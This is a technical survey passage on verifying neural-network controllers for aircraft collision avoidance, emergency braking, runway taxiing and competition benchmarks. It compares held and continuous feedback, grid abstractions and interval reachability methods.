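The comparison concerns networks that switch sharply between two behaviours, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), which rises from 0 to 1 around x = 0 and gets steeper as τ shrinks. Xie and Alanwar prove that a Taylor polynomial centred on the switching point becomes useless on intervals that extend more than πτ to either side, and that raising the degree makes it worse. For τ = 1 and x between −4 and 4, the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044.

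The difference is smaller in practice. On a competition problem in which a rotating arm steadies a cart, the two methods agreed to eight digits for the published starting box. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version completed the analysis for boxes up to 76 times as wide, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times.

### When the controller jumps

As τ goes to zero, the sigmoid becomes a jump. Choosing the advisory with the lowest score produces the same kind of jump, so the turn rate can be +3 degrees per second on one side of a decision boundary and −3 on the other.

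A system with a held controller can have a unique solution even if the controller's output jumps. The control is constant during each period, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one solution for that period if the plant's equation is Lipschitz in the state. Clavière and colleagues join these solutions end to end to get a unique run over the whole 20 seconds. Their argument requires only that the controller return one advisory for each state.

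Under continuous feedback, the right-hand side f(x, N(x)) itself jumps. *Finite Elements with Switch Detection for Numerical Optimal Control* (2023) explains that an ordinary solution must have a continuous rate of change, which such a jump rules out. The weaker Carathéodory definition requires only that the state equal its starting value plus the integral of its rate of change. This allows a run to change direction suddenly as it crosses a boundary, but the definition fails if the dynamics on both sides push the state towards the boundary.

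If the plant is dx/dt = u, with u = −1 for x ≥ 0 and u = +1 for x < 0, a run starting at x = 1 reaches zero after one second and cannot continue. The control would push the state back from either side, and the state cannot stay at zero because the controller prescribes a rate of change of −1 there. If each control value is instead held for a time h, the state moves from 0 to −h, returns to 0 and repeats forever. As h shrinks, the zigzag gets smaller but the number of switches per second grows without limit.

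At the boundary, Filippov's definition fills the gap by allowing every rate of change between the values on the two sides. In the example, these rates include 0, so the state can stay at zero, which the zigzag also approaches as h shrinks. According to *Finite Elements with Switch Detection for Numerical Optimal Control*, at least one Filippov solution always exists, but uniqueness requires further assumptions.

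Several solutions from one starting state would complicate the verification of collision avoidance. For example, a controller might command a strong left turn if an oncoming intruder is slightly to the right, and a strong right turn otherwise. If the intruder is exactly ahead, Filippov's definition allows every turn rate between the two, including zero. In one solution, the aircraft therefore flies straight into the intruder, although the controller never commands straight flight. An analysis that covers all Filippov solutions would have to report a possible collision. The held controller keeps the same turn command for a full second, after which the intruder is clearly to one side.

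*Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009), a tutorial, connects Filippov solutions with relays, friction and sliding. It also describes sample-and-hold solutions for control systems, in which the controller evaluates the input at the current state, holds it for some time and repeats. *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization* (Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues, 1997) uses solutions of this kind to prove that if controls can steer a system to its target from every state in a stable way, then some feedback law can do so too, although it may have to be discontinuous. For example, to stabilise a cart on a circular track, a controller must push it back to its goal from both sides, so it drives the cart clockwise from some positions and anticlockwise from others. If the controller's output changed continuously with position, it would be zero somewhere other than the goal, and a cart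 at that point would never leave.

ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks that output the control directly avoid the problem. Their activation functions are Lipschitz, including ReLU despite its kink, and combining them with weighted sums keeps the whole network Lipschitz. If the plant's equation is also Lipschitz, the system under continuous feedback has exactly one solution for as long as the state stays bounded. The ACAS Xu networks are Lipschitz too, and the jumps come only from the last step, which picks the advisory with the lowest score.

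ACAS Xu also depends on the hold because the current advisory selects the network that computes the next one, giving the controller a memory that updates once per second. Suppose that in some state the network for "clear of conflict" recommends "strong left" and the network for "strong left" recommends "clear of conflict". The held controller would then alternate between the two advisories every second. As the period shrank to zero, it would alternate infinitely fast, even if the state were far from any decision boundary. The loop also cannot be written as dx/dt = f(x, N(x)), because the next advisory depends on the current advisory as well as the state.

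### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS, one of the problems in the 2026 tool competition, is a related system that tells a pilot how to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues describe nine advisories, such as "do not descend", and the pilot receives one every second. Each previous advisory again has its own network, but here the system selects the advisory with the highest score. The pilot chooses the acceleration, and five of the nine advisories allow three values. The benchmark uses discrete time with a step of one second.

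The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. Some tools cannot analyze every acceleration the pilot might choose, so the competition also accepts two fixed rules, under which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

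| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach give the same verdicts in all eight cases. JuliaReach was run only with the middle acceleration, and its four verdicts match theirs. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms because they do not normally support discrete time with several networks. CROWN-Reach confirms at every step that only one advisory is possible for the whole set, so it avoids the branching that Clavière and colleagues had to limit. Immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, has no result for this problem.

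The networks could not have prevented the failures in the last two rows. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder with a climb rate of −28.5 feet per second and the pilot applies this acceleration immediately, the benchmark's formulas put the aircraft only 93 feet above the intruder after two seconds. With a climb rate of −25.5 feet per second, it is 99.5 feet above, which is still too close. Neither case is a collision, since the two aircraft do not meet horizontally until 25 seconds after the start.

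The verdict at −22.5 depends on how the pilot chooses an acceleration. Even at −19.5, the "verified" result covers only the two fixed rules, not every sequence of accelerations, because a different acceleration can lead to a different advisory a second later.

Checking only once per second matters less here than in the horizontal problem. If the acceleration is constant within each second, the altitude between two checks can go outside the range of the two checked values by at most an eighth of the acceleration times the square of the one-second interval, or about 1.3 feet.

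## An emergency braking system: why faster control is harder to verify

A controller that updates more often usually performs better, but its safety can be harder to prove. For a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead, Cai and colleagues proved far more starting states safe when the controller ran at 5 Hz than when it ran at 20 Hz, although the slower controller braked slightly worse. This happens because a cell abstraction adds an error once per control period, however short the period is.

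### The car and its camera

The state consists of the distance d to the stopped vehicle and the car's speed v. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a second turns this estimate and the speed into a braking force. The car must stop before d reaches zero.

Nobody can write down the set of all images that a real camera might produce at a distance of, say, 20 metres. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the distance and four latent variables, which vary the appearance of the scene. Together, the image generator and the controller form a single network that maps the state to a braking force, and a verifier can analyse it like any other network.

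A proof then covers the generator's images, which may differ from those on a real road. It also covers little variation in them, because the analysis keeps each of the four latent variables within 0.01 of zero, while the generator is designed to draw them from a standard normal distribution. All four would fall in that range in only about four in a billion draws.

The model updates the car's state every 0.05 seconds. In each period, d falls by 0.05·v, and v falls by 0.05 times the deceleration. This Euler step errs on the safe side for a braking car, because it overestimates the distance travelled by using the speed at the start of the period throughout. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the overestimate is less than a centimetre per period.

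### How the car creeps across the grid

The grid covers distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. It has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres wide and 0.3 metres per second high. For each cell, the analysis proceeds as follows:

1. It appends the car's equations of motion to the network as a last layer.
2. It simulates runs from the cell and notes the block of cells in which they end.
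3. It asks the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that every run from the cell ends in that block. If the proof fails, it enlarges the block and tries again.
4. It links the cell to every cell in the block.

A backward search from the collision states then marks every cell that may lead to a collision, and the remaining cells are safe for all time.

This analysis includes the car's motion in the network, so it keeps the dependency between state and control within each period and avoids the growth seen in the one-variable loop. But at 20 Hz it proved no cells safe, not even those where the car was far from the obstacle and almost stationary.

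Cai and colleagues explain the failure using the cell in the corner of the grid, where the distance is between 59.4 and 60 metres and the speed is at most 0.3 metres per second. In one period the car moves at most 0.015 metres, so a car that starts at 59.4 metres can reach 59.385 metres, which lies in the next cell. The abstraction works with whole cells, so it treats every distance down to 58.8 metres as reachable. In the next period the same thing happens at 58.8 metres, and so on. After 100 periods, or five seconds, the abstraction contains a collision. A real car at 0.3 metres per second would need more than three minutes to cover the distance.

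Braking may not end this creep, because the grid rounds speeds too. If the brakes take off less than 0.3 m/s in a period, the fastest car in the lowest row of cells is still moving at the end, and the abstraction again treats all speeds in that row as possible, including 0.3 m/s. To stop every car in the row between two roundings, the controller would have to brake at 6 m/s² or more, which is hard braking for a car that is barely moving.

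The same paper applies the method to a taxiing aircraft, where analysing one control period at a time is enough. The controller acts once per second, and the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts 0.87 metres sideways in one period, about five times the width of a cell, so rounding adds much less error relative to the movement. When the aircraft starts anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the computed set shrinks to 383 cells near the centreline. An earlier method that loses the dependency between state and control ends with 661 cells. When Cai and colleagues doubled the cell size in both directions and started the aircraft within 9 metres of the centreline, the one-period analysis could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

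### Why the error has no limit

Losing the dependency more often did only limited damage in the one-variable loop, but rounding to a grid adds the same error every period, no matter how short the period is. For the braking car, rounding can add up to 0.6 metres of false movement per period, equivalent to a false speed of up to 3 metres per second at 5 Hz, 12 at 20 Hz and 600 at 1,000 Hz.

The problem remains even with a stabilising controller. Suppose that an analysis of the one-variable loop keeps the dependency, but rounding widens its interval by one cell width w in every period. The true width shrinks to zero, but the computed width settles at w/(2(e^h − 1)), where the loop's contraction balances the rounding. This is about 5 cell widths for h = 0.1, 50 for h = 0.01 and 500 for h = 0.001.

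Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, prove a general result of this kind. They study systems in which a controller chooses one of several modes at each sampling instant, and in which any two runs with the same choices converge at some rate κ. The aim is to keep the grid model within a distance ε of the real system. If the two are ε apart, one period reduces the distance to e^(−κh)·ε, and rounding to the nearest grid point then adds at most η. The total stays within ε if

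η ≤ (1 − e^(−κh))·ε,

apart from constants that depend on how one measures distance. For short periods the right-hand side is close to κhε, so the grid spacing must shrink in proportion to the period.

Any precision is therefore possible at any control frequency, but the grid may become very large. In a voltage converter example, Girard, Pola and Tabuada use a period of 0.5 time units and need η to be at most ε/145. For their chosen precision, the model has 642,001 states. By the same formula, a period one tenth as long would require a grid ten times finer in each of the two dimensions, which gives about 64 million states.

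### Joining several periods into one network

Cai and colleagues round less often instead of refining the grid. They chain two or three copies of the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one larger network. The verifier bounds the state after two or three periods directly, and the analysis rounds only that result to whole cells. Each copy has its own four latent variables because the scene may look different in every image, so the network for three periods has 14 inputs instead of 6. To avoid missing an earlier collision, the analysis also checks the states after the first and second periods, but it does not compute later states from their rounded versions.

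With two periods joined, the analysis proves the corner cell safe. The car can still cross into the next cell, so the shorter creep alone cannot explain this. The proof probably succeeds because the brakes now have 0.1 seconds to slow the car by 0.3 m/s, which requires a deceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². Across the grid at 20 Hz, the number of cells proved safe rises from 0 to 384 with two periods joined and to 2,669 with three.

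Whether joining steps tightens the bounds depends on the verifier. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proves that joining steps never loosens the bounds for a class of methods that includes the backward substitution used by CROWN. Analysing the steps separately loses precision because it replaces each intermediate set with a simpler shape that contains it, and joining them avoids this loss. The paper also gives a counterexample in which a method that carries linear bounds forwards through the layers produces looser bounds for two joined steps than for two separate ones.

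Cai and colleagues report that joining more than three periods makes the network so large that the verifier is too slow. For the 10 Hz controller, the analysis took about 125 GPU-hours with single periods, 169 with two joined and 374 with three. These totals are only roughly comparable because they combine machines of different speeds. A grid three times finer in both directions would have nine times as many cells and take about 1,100 GPU-hours if each cell took as long as before. Joining periods therefore takes less computing time here than refining the grid, but each further halving of the control period doubles the number of copies needed to cover the same time, and continuous feedback would need infinitely many.

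### Slowing the controller down

Cai and colleagues then tried a different way to reduce the number of roundings, running the controller at 10 Hz and 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz. To estimate how much this worsened the braking, they simulated 5,000 runs from every cell and counted a cell as unsafe if any run collided.

| Control frequency | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, single periods | Proved safe, two joined | Proved safe, three joined | Inconclusive with three joined |
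|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 (38.7%) |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 (7.4%) |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 (3.5%) |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 20 Hz and 5 Hz. The table follows the main text.)

The number of unsafe cells rises by 1.7% at 10 Hz and by 4.4% at 5 Hz. Going from 20 Hz to 5 Hz makes 154 more cells unsafe, but lets the analysis prove 3,366 more cells safe. A designer who needs a proof might accept that trade-off, but the proof holds only if the car's controller runs at 5 Hz.

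The table also suggests that the time between roundings matters more than the control frequency. Two joined periods at 20 Hz and a single period at 10 Hz both last 0.1 seconds, and give 384 and 390 safe cells. With 0.2 seconds between roundings, the counts are 2,892 at 10 Hz and 2,859 at 5 Hz. To match the 0.6 seconds of the best result, the 20 Hz analysis would have to join twelve periods.

A larger network greatly increased the computation but hardly affected the precision. The network in the table has 8 convolutional layers, counting the image generator. Cai and colleagues also tested a version with 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the characteristic component of transformers. At 10 Hz it gave 390, 2,890 and 5,707 safe cells, almost the same as the smaller network, but the analysis took about 2,600 GPU-hours even with single periods.

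### CartPole: 500 updates without a grid

Frequent updates may also make verification harder for tools that use no grid. The 2026 tool competition includes CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues require the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. A proof must therefore follow the system through 500 updates, compared with at most 50 for each of the other eleven benchmarks.

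CORA proves the requirement only for a smaller set of starting states, with the range of each of the four state variables reduced to 40%. That leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returns "unknown", and JuliaReach and immrax report no result. CORA needed the same reduction a year earlier, according to the 2025 competition report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

The controller itself is probably not at fault. In 2024, when the benchmark first appeared, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that the statistical tool GoTube had verified it for the full starting set. GoTube's verdicts hold only with a chosen level of confidence, here 90%, so they are weaker than those of the other tools.

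Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency may make the analyses more conservative. The competition does not test this by running the same cart at a lower frequency, and CartPole also has an unusually narrow target. The length of the run alone is probably not the obstacle, since CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify the unicycle benchmark, which also lasts 10 seconds but has only 50 updates.

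The error from bounding the network did not accumulate in the one-variable loop, but the error from simplifying sets can grow with the number of updates. Replacing a complicated shape with a simpler one can add a fixed percentage to its size each time. If a tool did this once per update and each simplification added 1%, the set would be about 1.6 times as large as it should be after 50 updates and 145 times as large after 500.

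## A taxiing aircraft: removing the control period with local linear models

Shortening the control period made the braking car harder to verify. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues removed the period for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. They replaced the network with simple linear formulas, each covering a small region of the state space, so that a tool for differential equations could analyse the loop under continuous feedback. Their analysis marks 84% of the states as safe, compared with none for a controller that updates 100 times a second. However, the 84% relies on bounds they could not prove for most of the state space, and the two cases differ in more than the controller.

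### The aircraft and the original analysis at 1 Hz

The state consists of the cross-track position p, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between its direction and the runway. Both can be positive or negative. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so a steering angle φ gives

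dp/dt = 5 sin θ and dθ/dt = tan φ, with dθ/dt in radians per second.

A camera on the right wing films the runway. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and both angles in degrees.

An aircraft that is 10 metres off the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers back at 7.4 degrees.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gave the first closed-loop proof for this system. It introduced the approach that the braking study later used, in which a generative network replaces the camera. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, each shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Two latent variables control details such as how much of the dashed centreline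 is visible. The generator draws each variable uniformly from −1 to 1, but the analysis covers only −0.8 to 0.8 because images near the limits contained visible flaws. That still covers 64% of all draws, a far larger share than in the braking study.

Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce, to show how much a proof about generated images leaves out. The test revealed that one of their two candidate generators had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so they used the other for the proof.

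The grid divides positions from −11 to 11 metres and heading errors from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and 0.47 degrees high. The controller updates once per second. For each cell, a network verifier finds the smallest and largest possible steering angles to within 0.0001. The analysis combines these with the extreme positions and headings in the cell to bound the state one second later, which loses the dependency between state and control.

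Katz and colleagues checked whether the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline, and whether it moves towards the centre. They proved the first property for every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. For the second, they proved that every run starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees enters a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

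### Why the bounds become circular without a hold

Without the hold, bounds on the network must cover the whole region that the aircraft passes through during the step, not just the starting cell. But that region depends on the steering, which the network controls. This circularity also arose with the collision-avoidance system, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem.

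The region can be much larger than the cell. Suppose an aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, heading 10 degrees away from it, and the network estimates its state perfectly. After one second of continuous steering, it is 5.55 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 3.2 degrees. A box around all the runs that start in one cell at that starting point has more than 60 times the cell's area. This calculation and the others below that assume perfect estimates are the author's own.

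### The algorithm

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues guess the region by simulation, analyse the step on the assumption that the guess is right, and then check the guess. For each cell, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates runs from random states in the cell for one analysis step and draws a box around their start and end points.
2. It enlarges this box by a chosen percentage, in case the simulations missed the most extreme runs.
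3. It fits a linear formula to the network's steering commands in the enlarged box.
4. It finds the largest and smallest differences between the network and the formula. These set the limits of an uncertainty band around the formula.
5. It puts the formula and the band into the plant's equation. CORA then computes the states that the aircraft can reach at the end of the step and those it can pass through on the way.
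6. It checks that all of these states lie inside the enlarged box. If they do not, it repeats the procedure with a larger box.
7. It links the cell to every cell that the aircraft can occupy at the end of the step.

After step 4, the steering angle has the form

φ = ap + bθ + c + w, with w between the limits of the band.

CORA treats w as an unknown disturbance that can change at any moment. The network no longer appears in the equation, but the formula keeps most of the dependency between state and control, because states farther from the centreline still get stronger steering.

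The check in step 6 justifies the assumption. The formula and its band describe the network only inside the box, so CORA's result would be invalid if a run could leave the box. But a run would have to reach the edge before leaving, while the formula still applied, so CORA's sets would include that point on the edge. The formal rule behind this argument appears in the quadcopter case.

The one-variable loop from earlier shows how the check can fail at first. Suppose the network's output differs from −3x by at most 0.05, so that dx/dt = −2x + w with w between −0.05 and 0.05. Simulated runs with u = −3x start in [0.9, 1.1] and end in [0.737, 0.901] after 0.1 seconds, so the first box is [0.737, 1.1]. But with the disturbance, the state can fall to 0.732. If the algorithm extends the box by 1% of its width at each end, the lower end is 0.733, which is still too high, and the check fails. If it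 extends the box by 10%, the lower end is 0.701 and the check succeeds.

The algorithm keeps the links from failed attempts, which can reduce precision by adding unnecessary links but cannot hide a dangerous one. The links record only where the aircraft is at the end of a step, so a search through them cannot detect an aircraft that leaves the runway and returns within the same step. With one-second steps and perfect estimates, such an aircraft would go at most about 9 centimetres over the edge.

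As with the braking car, a backward search through the links then finds the cells that count as safe for all time. A forward search follows the links from a set of starting cells until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Other tools had already analysed neural networks with continuous feedback, as the competition benchmarks show, although the paper presents its method as the first to verify them. The method does suit a network that reads images, because such a network would be hard to put directly into a differential equation.

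### What the analysis found

For comparison, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues adapted their method to held controllers at four frequencies, rounding to cells once per control period. The table gives the share of the state space for which the aircraft stays on the runway, according to each analysis.

| Controller | Share verified |
|---|---|
| Held, 1 Hz | 90% |
| Held, 2 Hz | 89% |
| Held, 10 Hz | 76% |
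| Held, 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous feedback | 84% |
| Continuous feedback, band widened by 10% | 83% |

The forward search shows the same pattern. When the aircraft starts within 9 metres of the centreline with a heading error below 10 degrees, the computed set grows uncontrollably as the held controller's frequency rises, but shrinks to a small region under continuous feedback.

No method could reach 100%, because some aircraft start too close to the edge and point outwards. With a heading error of 30 degrees and perfect estimates, the aircraft drifts about 2.5 metres further out before the steering rule turns it back. Under continuous feedback, about 5% of the states on the runway lead off it in this way. The analysis therefore leaves only about 11% of those states undecided if the 84% refers to the runway alone. (It probably does. The grid also includes a metre beyond each edge, and if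 those cells counted as failures, even a perfect analysis at 1 Hz could verify only about 87%, less than the 90% in the table.)

### The band is not a proved bound

The results depend on the uncertainty band being correct. If the network's output falls outside the band at a state that the search in step 4 missed, CORA's sets may leave out real runs. The check in step 6 would not detect this, because it assumes the band is correct and tests only whether the aircraft stays in the box.

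ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove the bands afterwards with two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For each cell, the verifier had to show that

lower limit ≤ N(x) − (ap + bθ + c) ≤ upper limit

for every state in the box and every allowed image. Network verifiers usually accept conditions on a network's output alone, but this condition also involves its input. For α,β-CROWN they therefore added a skip connection, which copies the input to the output, and a linear layer that combines the two.

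The verifiers returned no answer for about 80% of the cells. α,β-CROWN timed out on most of them, even with a 12-hour limit, and nnenum stopped with errors on most. When the verifiers did return an answer, they usually confirmed that the band was correct, but in a few cells they found outputs that exceeded the band's limit by around 5%.

In response, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widened every band by 10% and repeated the analysis. The verified share fell by only one percentage point, so the result does not depend on bands that are barely wide enough. But the 5% errors come from the one-fifth of cells that the verifiers could handle, and errors in the rest could be larger. The paper reports no proof that the wider bands are correct.

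An unproved band also affects other cells. A cell counts as safe for all time only if the links from every cell that can follow it are correct. Nearly all safe runs end up near the centreline, so if the bands there remain unproved, almost no starting state has a complete proof. The 84% is therefore a plausible estimate of what a proof might achieve, but the paper does not provide that proof.

The held controllers in the table have the same weakness, because the adapted method also takes its bounds on the network from the sampled band. The 1 Hz analysis by Katz and colleagues does not, because a verifier computed its steering bounds.

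Later tests suggest that the missing checks may now be feasible. ArjomandBigdeli and Bak submitted 60 of the band queries to an annual competition for network verifiers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the four tools that attempted these queries, including α,β-CROWN, solved all of them, confirming 59 bands and refuting one. The competition limits the total time for such a set to six hours, an average of six minutes per query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of twelve tools solved all 60, again confirming 59 bands and refuting one.

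Neither report explains how the proposers chose these 60 queries from more than 16,000, and the chosen queries may be among the easier ones. If they are typical, checking every cell at six minutes each would take one machine at most 68 days, and many machines could share the work. Any band that the check refuted would have to be widened and its cell analyzed again.

Alternatively, CROWN's two proved linear bounds could replace the fitted formula and its band, making the separate check unnecessary. However, the resulting enclosure might be wider than the sampled band, which would reduce the verified share.

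### Continuous control or a longer analysis step?

With perfect estimates and small angles, the aircraft's swings around the centreline shrink by about 23% per second at 1 Hz, and by about 20% per second at 10 Hz, at 100 Hz and under continuous feedback. The last three loops behave almost identically, but the analysis verifies 76% of the states at 10 Hz, 0% at 100 Hz and 84% under continuous feedback, so the 0% does not mean that fast control is dangerous.

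The verified share is 0% because the grid causes the same kind of creep as with the braking car. The heading cannot change by a whole cell in 0.01 seconds unless the aircraft steers at almost 40 degrees, nearly twice the largest angle the steering rule gives for any state on the grid. The abstraction therefore contains runs that creep from cell to cell across the whole runway without turning. Every cell has such a run leading off one edge or the other, so no cell can be verified, even with exact bounds on the network.

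The creep depends on the time between roundings, so it would affect continuous feedback just as much if the analysis rounded to cells every 0.01 seconds. With perfect estimates, the roundings must be at least about 0.06 seconds apart to prevent it, because the steering rule turns the aircraft by about 7.4 degrees per second near the edge of the runway and needs that long to turn it by the height of one cell. At 10 Hz the heading has to leave its row near the edge, which stops the creep and explains why the analysis can still verify most states.

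The continuous analysis must therefore have used a step longer than about 0.06 seconds, or it too would have verified nothing. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do not state the step length, so we cannot isolate the effect of continuous feedback from the table. If the step was one second, the matching held controller is the one at 1 Hz, and removing the hold lowered the verified share from 90% to 84%. If it was 0.1 seconds, the match is the controller at 10 Hz, and removing the hold raised the share from 76% to 84%.

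Even with equal steps, the comparison would not isolate the effect of continuous control. The continuous analysis keeps the dependency between state and control through its linear formula, whereas the held version appears to use only an interval of steering angles for each cell. An analysis of a held controller can also keep this dependency and round to cells less often. Cai and colleagues kept the dependency for the 1 Hz controller. By also joining two control periods, so that the analysis rounds only every two seconds, they reduced the final set for the same controller from 383 cells to 240.

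A fairer test would analyse the 100 Hz controller but round to cells only as often as in the continuous case. With one-second steps, the method of Cai and colleagues would have to join 100 copies of the network, which is impractical. Linear formulas would require much less computation, because all 100 updates within a step could use the same formula and band. Since the aircraft behaves almost the same at 100 Hz as under continuous feedback, the verified share should be close to 84%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do not report such a test, which would show whether the continuous model is needed for fast controllers.

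### From infinite frequency to a real computer

The control frequency of a real system is neither fixed nor infinite, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues regard their method as a step towards verifying controllers whose frequency varies.

Even with fully proved bands, the result for continuous feedback would not cover an aircraft whose computer updates ten times a second, because the aircraft steers according to an old state between updates. With perfect estimates, the old command differs from the current one by at most about 1.2 degrees anywhere on the grid. Widening the band by that amount would cover every controller that updates at least ten times a second, even irregularly. However, 1.2 degrees is a sixth of the steering angle that brings an aircraft back from the edge of the runway, so widening the band might noticeably reduce the number of states verified. The quadcopter case uses this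 approach to cover a controller with irregular updates.

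## Competition benchmarks: the same networks analysed with and without the hold

The taxiing study fitted linear formulas to simulated data before it could analyse continuous feedback. The tool immrax avoids this step by running a network verifier repeatedly during the reachability analysis. Since 2025 it has taken part in the annual competition in which CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach analyse held controllers, so the competition reports contain results for the same plants and networks with and without the hold. One of these controllers, for a pendulum, meets its requirement only with the hold.

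### A box with moving sides

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) analyses loops of the form dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w), where w is a disturbance with known bounds. It encloses the reachable states in a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each of the n state variables. These 2n limits obey a differential equation called the embedding system. Solving it once from the starting box gives an enclosure for every later time.

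The method works because a run can leave the box only through one of its sides. The upper limit of a variable therefore has to rise only as fast as the variable can rise on the upper side, where the variable equals that limit.

To find how fast each side must move, the method needs bounds on the plant and on the network. For the plant it uses a decomposition function F, which separates the influences that raise a rate of change from those that lower it. If dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₃, for example, the lowest rate combines the lowest x₂ with the highest x₃, so F₁ = a₂ − b₃. Exchanging a and b gives the highest rate, b₂ − a₃. For the network it uses an inclusion function, which takes any box of states and returns a lower bound p and an upper bound q on the control. CROWN's linear bounds provide one, because the smallest and largest values of a linear formula over a box lie at its corners. Leaving out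 the disturbance, which enters in the same way as the control, the limits then obey

da_i/dt = F_i(a, b, p, q) and db_i/dt = F_i(b, a, q, p).

The embedding system avoids the circularity of the taxiing study because at each instant it needs bounds on the network only for the current box. It requires no advance estimate of where the states will be at the end of a step.

The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the embedding system. Jafarpour and colleagues approximate that solution with ordinary numerical solvers, and the theorem does not cover the solvers' small errors. A fully rigorous proof would have to bound those errors, as the validated integrator in the collision-avoidance study does.

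### Three ways to bound the network

The limits p and q can come from the whole box or only from the side in question. Jafarpour and colleagues compare three variants:

- The global variant bounds the network over the whole box and uses the same p and q for every side.
- The hybrid variant computes CROWN's linear bounds once for the whole box, but evaluates them separately on each side.
- The local variant runs CROWN again for each side.

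The global variant loses the dependency between state and control. For the one-variable loop dx/dt = x + u with u = −3x, its interval bounds a and b follow da/dt = a − 3b and db/dt = b − 3a. The width b − a therefore grows by a factor of 54.6 every second, as in the earlier interval calculation for very short control periods. The hybrid and local variants work like the edge method described with that calculation, which is exact in one dimension.

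With more state variables, they lose part of the dependency. The table shows how much for the two-variable loop from earlier, dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The starting box is a square with sides of length 1, and the bounds on the controller are exact. (These numbers are the author's own calculation.)

| Method | Width in x₁ after 1 s | Width in x₂ after 1 s |
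|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.99 | 11.8 |
| Hybrid or local | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Controller substituted into the plant's equations | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| True reachable set | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the upper side for x₂, the hybrid variant uses the correct value of x₂ in both the plant and the controller. But x₁ can still take any value in the box, so the calculation pairs the highest x₁ in the plant's term with the lowest x₁ in the controller's term, −3x₁. Substituting the controller first merges the two terms into −2x₁, so x₁ can no longer take two values at once. For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues give a formula that makes this substitution with a network's linear bounds, and prove that its boxes are never larger than the hybrid ones.

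The remaining excess in the third row comes from the shape of the box. The states rotate and shear as they move, and an upright box around them includes empty corners. In their later journal paper, Jafarpour and colleagues note that even the best embedding of this kind can have an error proportional to the size of the starting set.

For ReLU networks, the 2023 conference paper proves that the local box always lies inside the hybrid box, and the hybrid box inside the global one. For other activation functions, all three boxes are valid, but the paper does not prove which is smallest.

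A hold would not help this method. A held control stays constant between updates while the state moves, so the box must bound the control separately from the state, and the calculation at each side of the box loses the link between the two. In the one-variable loop with a period of 0.1 seconds, this brings back the growth by a factor of 33.5 every second, whereas the box is exact under continuous feedback. The hold makes proofs easier for tools that can express the control in terms of the starting state, such as those based on Taylor models, but continuous feedback can be easier for simple boxes.

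### Tests on a vehicle and a quadrotor

Jafarpour and colleagues compared the variants on a vehicle whose state consists of two coordinates, the heading and the speed. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons sets the driving force and the angle of the front wheels. It learned to imitate a controller that plans ahead by optimisation and issues a new command every 0.25 seconds. The training data came from 65,000 simulated runs with 20 commands each, or 1.3 million examples.

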